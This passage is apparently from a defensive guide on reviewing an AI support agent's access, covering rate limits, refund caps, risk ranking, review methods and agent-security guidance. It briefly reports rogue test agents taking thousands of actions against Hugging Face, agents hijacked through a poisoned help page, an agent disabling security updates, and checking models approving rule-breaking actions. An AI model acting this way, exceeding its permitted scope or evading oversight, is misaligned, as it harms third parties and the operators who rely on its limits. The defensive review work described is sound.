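The final step is to count how many actions the agent could take before someone notices and stops it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident carried out about 17,600 actions over five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, or roughly four and a half, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That is about 150 to 160 actions an hour. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and expects them to pause the work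 if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. At that average rate, agents could still take some 150 actions in the hour after detection, and probably more in a burst.

The shop can make the same calculation. Suppose a faulty update makes its support agent work through old tickets again at full speed, and that it takes 45 minutes for somebody to notice and 5 to stop it:

| | Without a limit | With a limit |
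|---|---|---|
| Emails, at 20 a minute | 1,000 | 30, with a limit of 30 an hour |
| Refunds, at 6 a minute and up to $100 each | 300, worth up to $30,000 | At most $500, with a limit of $500 a day |

Halving the response time would halve the damage in the middle column, but the limits reduce it far more and work even when nobody is awake. They still have to leave room for normal work. The shop handles 200 tickets a day, so 30 emails an hour is usually enough, but after a faulty delivery the agent might reach the refund limit by noon. Somebody then has to raise the limit or let customers wait until the next day.

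The reviewer should also check what the agent leaves half done when it is shut down. If the shutdown comes after the payment service has sent a refund but before the harness has recorded it, the agent may issue the refund again when it restarts. Giving each refund a number that the payment service accepts only once prevents this.

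## Ranking the findings and deciding what may ship

By this point the reviewer may have dozens of findings, and the team will rarely fix them all before the release date. Somebody has to decide which ones are serious enough to delay the release.

The reviewer should rank each finding first by the worst outcome the agent could cause and whether anyone could undo it, and then by how likely that outcome is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't say which should count most.

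Likelihood comes last because it is the hardest to estimate. A reviewer can look up what a login allows in a few minutes, but can only guess the chance that someone hijacks the agent next year, and a clean record barely improves that guess. The shop would need about 600 years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.5% a year.

### An invented example: what the shop could lose in a year

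These invented figures describe the shop's support agent before any repairs. The agent handles 73,000 tickets a year and issues one wrong refund per 2,000 tickets, or 36.5 a year. If the average wrong refund is $400, these errors cost $14,600 a year. With a cap of $100 per refund, they would cost at most $3,650.

The agent can also read all 40,000 customer records. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that an attacker hijacks it and copies them all, and that each exposed record costs the shop $100 in legal fees, letters and lost business. The worst case is a loss of $4 million, and the expected loss is 0.5% of that, or $20,000 a year. If the agent could open only the record of the customer on the ticket, a hijacked session would expose one record and cost $100.

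| | Expected loss a year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds, no cap | $14,600 | Whatever the payment account can pay out |
| Wrong refunds, $100 cap | At most $3,650 | $100 per refund |
| Stolen records, all within reach | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Stolen records, one within reach | $0.50 | $100 per hijacked session |

The possible theft of records is more serious than the wrong refunds, even though their expected losses are about equal. The shop can absorb a few hundred dollars of wrong refunds every week, but a single $4 million loss might close it, and nobody can get the records back from the thief. A 0.5% yearly chance of theft also adds up to about 5% over ten years.

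If a more reliable model made a hijacking ten times less likely, the expected loss from stolen records would fall to $2,000 a year, but the worst case would still be $4 million unless the agent's login gave it access to fewer records.

The shop's repairs could therefore go in this order:

1. Revoke the forgotten hosting token, which could delete every project. This takes minutes, so it needn't wait for the rest of the ranking.
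2. Replace `run_sql` with the repaired `get_order` and give the agent a login that can't read the whole table. The agent doesn't ship until this works.
3. Cap refunds at $100 and limit the total per day. This also has to happen before the release, but it takes only a few lines of code.
4. Add the 60-day limit to the refund rules. This can wait a few weeks, because the cap already limits each mistake.
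5. Accept that the agent will sometimes promise a wrong delivery date, and keep checking a sample of its replies.

A simple rule is to release an agent only if no single wrong or hijacked action could cause a loss that the company can neither reverse nor absorb. Someone who would have to answer for such a loss should apply the rule. Delegation Risk Framework warns that teams that earn bonuses for shipping features and face no penalty for safety incidents will treat a safety review as an obstacle.

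### Where such estimates mislead

The ranking by expected loss depends on a guess about the yearly chance of a hijacking. If that chance were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss from stolen records would be $12,000, and the refunds would move to the top of the list. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 0.3% from 0.5%. The ranking by worst outcome would stay the same.

The $100 worst case applies to only one session. If an attacker alters a help page that the agent reads for every ticket, and the reviewer has missed a way to send data out, the losses can add up across sessions. The agent has permission to open customers' records one at a time and opens up to 200 a day, so a week could expose 1,400 records and cost $140,000. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on such accumulation as one of the main gaps in current designs. The shop can at least cap the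 number of records the agent opens per hour and alert someone when it reaches the cap.

Many teams rate each finding "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving it a dollar figure. Ratings are quicker, but they can hide large differences. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (single operations that a program can request from a service) and one that reaches 355.

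The paper also reports that there was no single smallest set of permissions for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. The competing sets always allowed different operations, yet rating scales mostly put them at the same level. A reviewer facing this choice should write down what each set allows and let the owner of the data decide.

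### What each review method can reveal

| Shortcut | Reading the design | Scanning the code | Comparing permissions with logs | Live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded or overly general tools | Yes, if the tool list is current | Partly | Only tools that went unused | Partly |
| Model output that runs unchecked | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes, for the inputs tried |
| Secrets the agent can read | Rarely | Yes, in standard formats | No | Yes, in the places searched |
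| Credentials that allow too much | Partly | Rarely | Only permissions that went unused | Yes, for the actions tried |
| Acting with the wrong person's rights | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, with two users |
| Dangerous combinations of access | Yes, with a data-flow diagram | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rules that exist only in the prompt | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Approval steps that stop nothing | Rarely | Partly | No | Yes, with planted requests |
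| Damage that nobody can undo | Partly | Rarely | No | Yes, with a trial restore |

Live tests reveal the most, but only about what someone thought to try. Comparing permissions with logs reveals the least, but software can do it every week at almost no cost. Code scanners are strongest where text flows from the model to a sink and weak on anything controlled from a provider's settings page. A reviewer with only a day could spend the morning on the design and the tool list, and the afternoon testing the two or three worst possible outcomes identified that morning.

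All four methods can miss what Parisel calls gatekeeping, in which an agent can't open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access. If the shop had an agent that handled employees' access requests, that agent might let a stranger into the customer database without having permission to read the records itself. The inventory should therefore include everything an agent can approve.

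A safeguard also needs evidence that it works. Delegation Risk Framework gives the example of a rate limit so high that it never triggers, and recommends keeping test data that shows each safeguard blocking something. Before the release, the reviewer should test every important limit with a call it should refuse. Surapani and colleagues trace a refused call from the person's instruction through the check to the audit record, and the shop can do the same with a $140 refund. If the refusal doesn't appear in the log, nobody will notice when an attacker starts testing the limit.

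### What tight limits cost

Every limit will sometimes block a legitimate request. The agent may then give up or look for another way to complete it, and a customer waits while an employee resolves the problem.

People also work around controls that slow them down, as many Claude Code users did by bypassing permission checks. A restriction can therefore make a company less safe. For example, an employee whose official assistant can't open a spreadsheet may paste it into a private chatbot account, where the company has no limits or logs.

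The measured loss of useful work varies widely. Progent lost almost no tasks, CaMeL lost about one-twelfth of them, and Claude Code's auto mode blocked 37% of acceptable actions in November. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three designs.

Surapani and colleagues point out in their September survey that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate such controls, and call for tests that measure wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delay, as well as blocked attacks. Until more tests do, a vendor can truthfully advertise that its product stops 99% of attacks without mentioning how much ordinary work it also stops.

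A team can estimate its own costs. Suppose 1% of the shop's tickets, or 730 a year, deserve a refund of more than $100, and each takes an employee eight minutes, which costs $4. The $100 cap then costs $2,920 a year in staff time and saves at least $10,950 in wrong refunds. The cost would equal that $10,950 if 3.75% of tickets deserved a refund above the cap. Beyond that rate, the shop should consider a higher cap, although even an expensive cap protects it against a hijacked agent that tries to empty the payment account.

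The objection to tight limits is strongest for approval steps and for classifiers that judge each action, because they can interrupt legitimate work every day. It is much weaker for limits that remove access the task never needs. For example, removing `export_customers` from the shop's support agent doesn't make anyone wait.

Software may also make narrow permissions easier to assign. Companies usually give employees permissions by role because nobody has time to change a person's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are different because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. It found that software could feasibly work out each task's permissions from the agent's role, the company's policy and the task itself. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it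 is, but this protects the shop only if the agent can't reach another copy. According to the paper, the method also needs more work before companies can deploy it.

### When a shortcut is acceptable

A shortcut is acceptable if the damage would be easy to repair even if the agent did everything wrong. Suppose a developer is testing an agent that summarises public web pages, and runs it on a virtual machine that the developer deletes every evening. Giving the agent administrator rights on that machine is fine, provided the machine contains no passwords or private files and can't contact the company's internal systems. Working out narrower permissions would take longer than rebuilding the machine.

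Two risks remain in this set-up. The agent needs a key for its model provider and can overspend with it, so somebody has to set a spending limit. It can also harm other people's systems through its internet connection, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face, so the developer should allow access only to the websites the experiment needs.

Accepting a risk also makes sense when the repair would cost more than the damage, as with the wrong delivery dates. The reviewer should record who accepted the risk, why, and until when. Delegation Risk Framework recommends end dates on all approvals. Letting the access itself expire is safest, because people ignore calendar reminders. Otherwise the administrator rights may still be there when the experiment becomes a product.

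A limited release can reduce the harm from mistakes while the team learns how the agent behaves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with little access and autonomy and increasing both in stages. The shop might begin with 20 tickets a day and refunds of up to $20. A first month without errors would be a poor reason to remove these limits, because an agent that issues one wrong refund per 2,000 tickets on average has a 74% chance of handling the month's 600 tickets without issuing any.

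### Reviewing again when something changes

Delegation Risk Framework shows how quickly a review can go out of date. In its invented example, a component that can only read files starts with an estimated risk of $100. The risk rises to $500 when the component gains the ability to write files in week 4, to $2,000 when it gains network access in week 8, and to $10,000 when it gains the ability to run programs in week 12. Nobody reassesses the component, so the team still uses the week 1 budget.

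Here, granting a seemingly routine request for network access let a component that could already read files send them to strangers. The reviewer therefore has to assess each new capability together with those the component already has.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case involving a support agent much like the shop's. A company adds another supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

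What to repeat depends on the change:

- After a new tool or a changed tool description, update the inventory, check what the model can pass to the tool, and redraw the data-flow diagram.
- After a wider scope, work out the worst outcome again and rerun the script that tries forbidden actions.
- After a new data source, find out who can write to it and whether it contains private data.
- After a new model, repeat the tests that depend on behaviour, such as the decoy credential and the tool that returns temporary errors.

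A new model doesn't change what the agent can reach, so the ranking by worst outcome remains valid and reviewers only need to reassess the likelihoods. Providers replace models often, which is another reason to rank by outcome first.

Delegation Risk Framework also recommends reassessing at least every quarter, which catches changes that nobody reported. Most of the work can be automated. If the team keeps the plain scripts from the first review, it can run them after every update and investigate whenever an action that used to fail now succeeds.

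Near misses are another reason to repeat the review. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines them as events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the shop's refund check blocks a $9,000 refund, the cap has worked, but somebody should still find out why the agent tried to issue it.

### What official and industry guidance recommends, and what is binding

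Most of the guidance on agents is voluntary. The broadest official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released on 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- privilege risks, such as an agent with more access than its job needs
- design and configuration risks, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up
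- behaviour risks, such as an agent that turns off security updates to avoid restarts
- structural risks, in which a failure spreads through connected agents and tools
- accountability risks, in which nobody can establish what caused an action

The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. A strict reading would rule out the shop's agent, which opens customer records and pays out money. Many companies already use agents in ways this advice would not allow, and they should at least record their reasons.

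The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, but this can fail. In the November test of coding agents, checking models approved most of the actions that broke a rule they hadn't been told about. Because the agencies reserve human approval for high-stakes actions, a company that follows their advice should still enforce simple limits in code.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) can help decide who should make a repair. It makes developers responsible for limiting permissions to the current task and checking tool access before each action, companies that deploy agents responsible for setting the points where an agent needs fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms responsible for providing isolated environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in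 August, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, gives builders more technical detail. It covers how to design, develop and deploy single agents and teams of agents, including access controls, protection while the agent runs, the supply chain and testing.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* has the narrower purpose of giving different agent platforms a common way to attach policy checks. It began in May as an open-source project coordinated by two people at the security company Zenity, and OWASP announced in September that it had taken the project over. Under the standard, the platform pauses at set points, such as when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or starts a sub-agent. A policy then allows, refuses or changes the action. The standard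 also covers logs and inventories of what an agent contains.

The shop could write its refund rules once and keep them if it switches to another framework that supports the standard. The standard doesn't supply the rules, and like any policy check, it covers only the calls that pass through it. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation, so a product that "supports ACS" could support either one.

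The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several relevant projects, but its main documents on agents are unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and Biometric Update reports that the planned result is a practice guide with worked examples. NIST has also warned that many weaknesses in how agents log in have troubled identity systems for decades. It followed this in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

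NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the versions for single agents and for teams of agents as proposals. The title follows a US executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for recent US guidance should also include "SI agents".

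The *Key Practices* from October are finished and more specific. They advise organisations to limit network access to a strict allowlist where possible, to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to test controls before relying on them. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so a company that adopts it should make sure its ordinary security procedures cover those actions.

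| Guidance or law | Main audience | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Advice |
| *Securing Agentic Applications V2* | Builders and security teams | Advice |
| Agent Control Standard | Makers and users of agent platforms | Voluntary technical standard |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Voluntary practices |
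| NIST's agent identity project and control overlays | Organisations that use agents | In development |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Binding, with some duties starting in December 2027 |

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and to send more detail within 72, as Constantin reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the law covers products and not how a company deploys them. A manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in its agent, but the law doesn't cover a decision by the shop to give a sound agent an administrator's login.

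Other laws may still apply. Data protection law in many countries requires a company to keep customers' records secure, whether an employee or an agent opens them. Voluntary guidance can also become binding if a customer or an insurer writes it into a contract with the shop.
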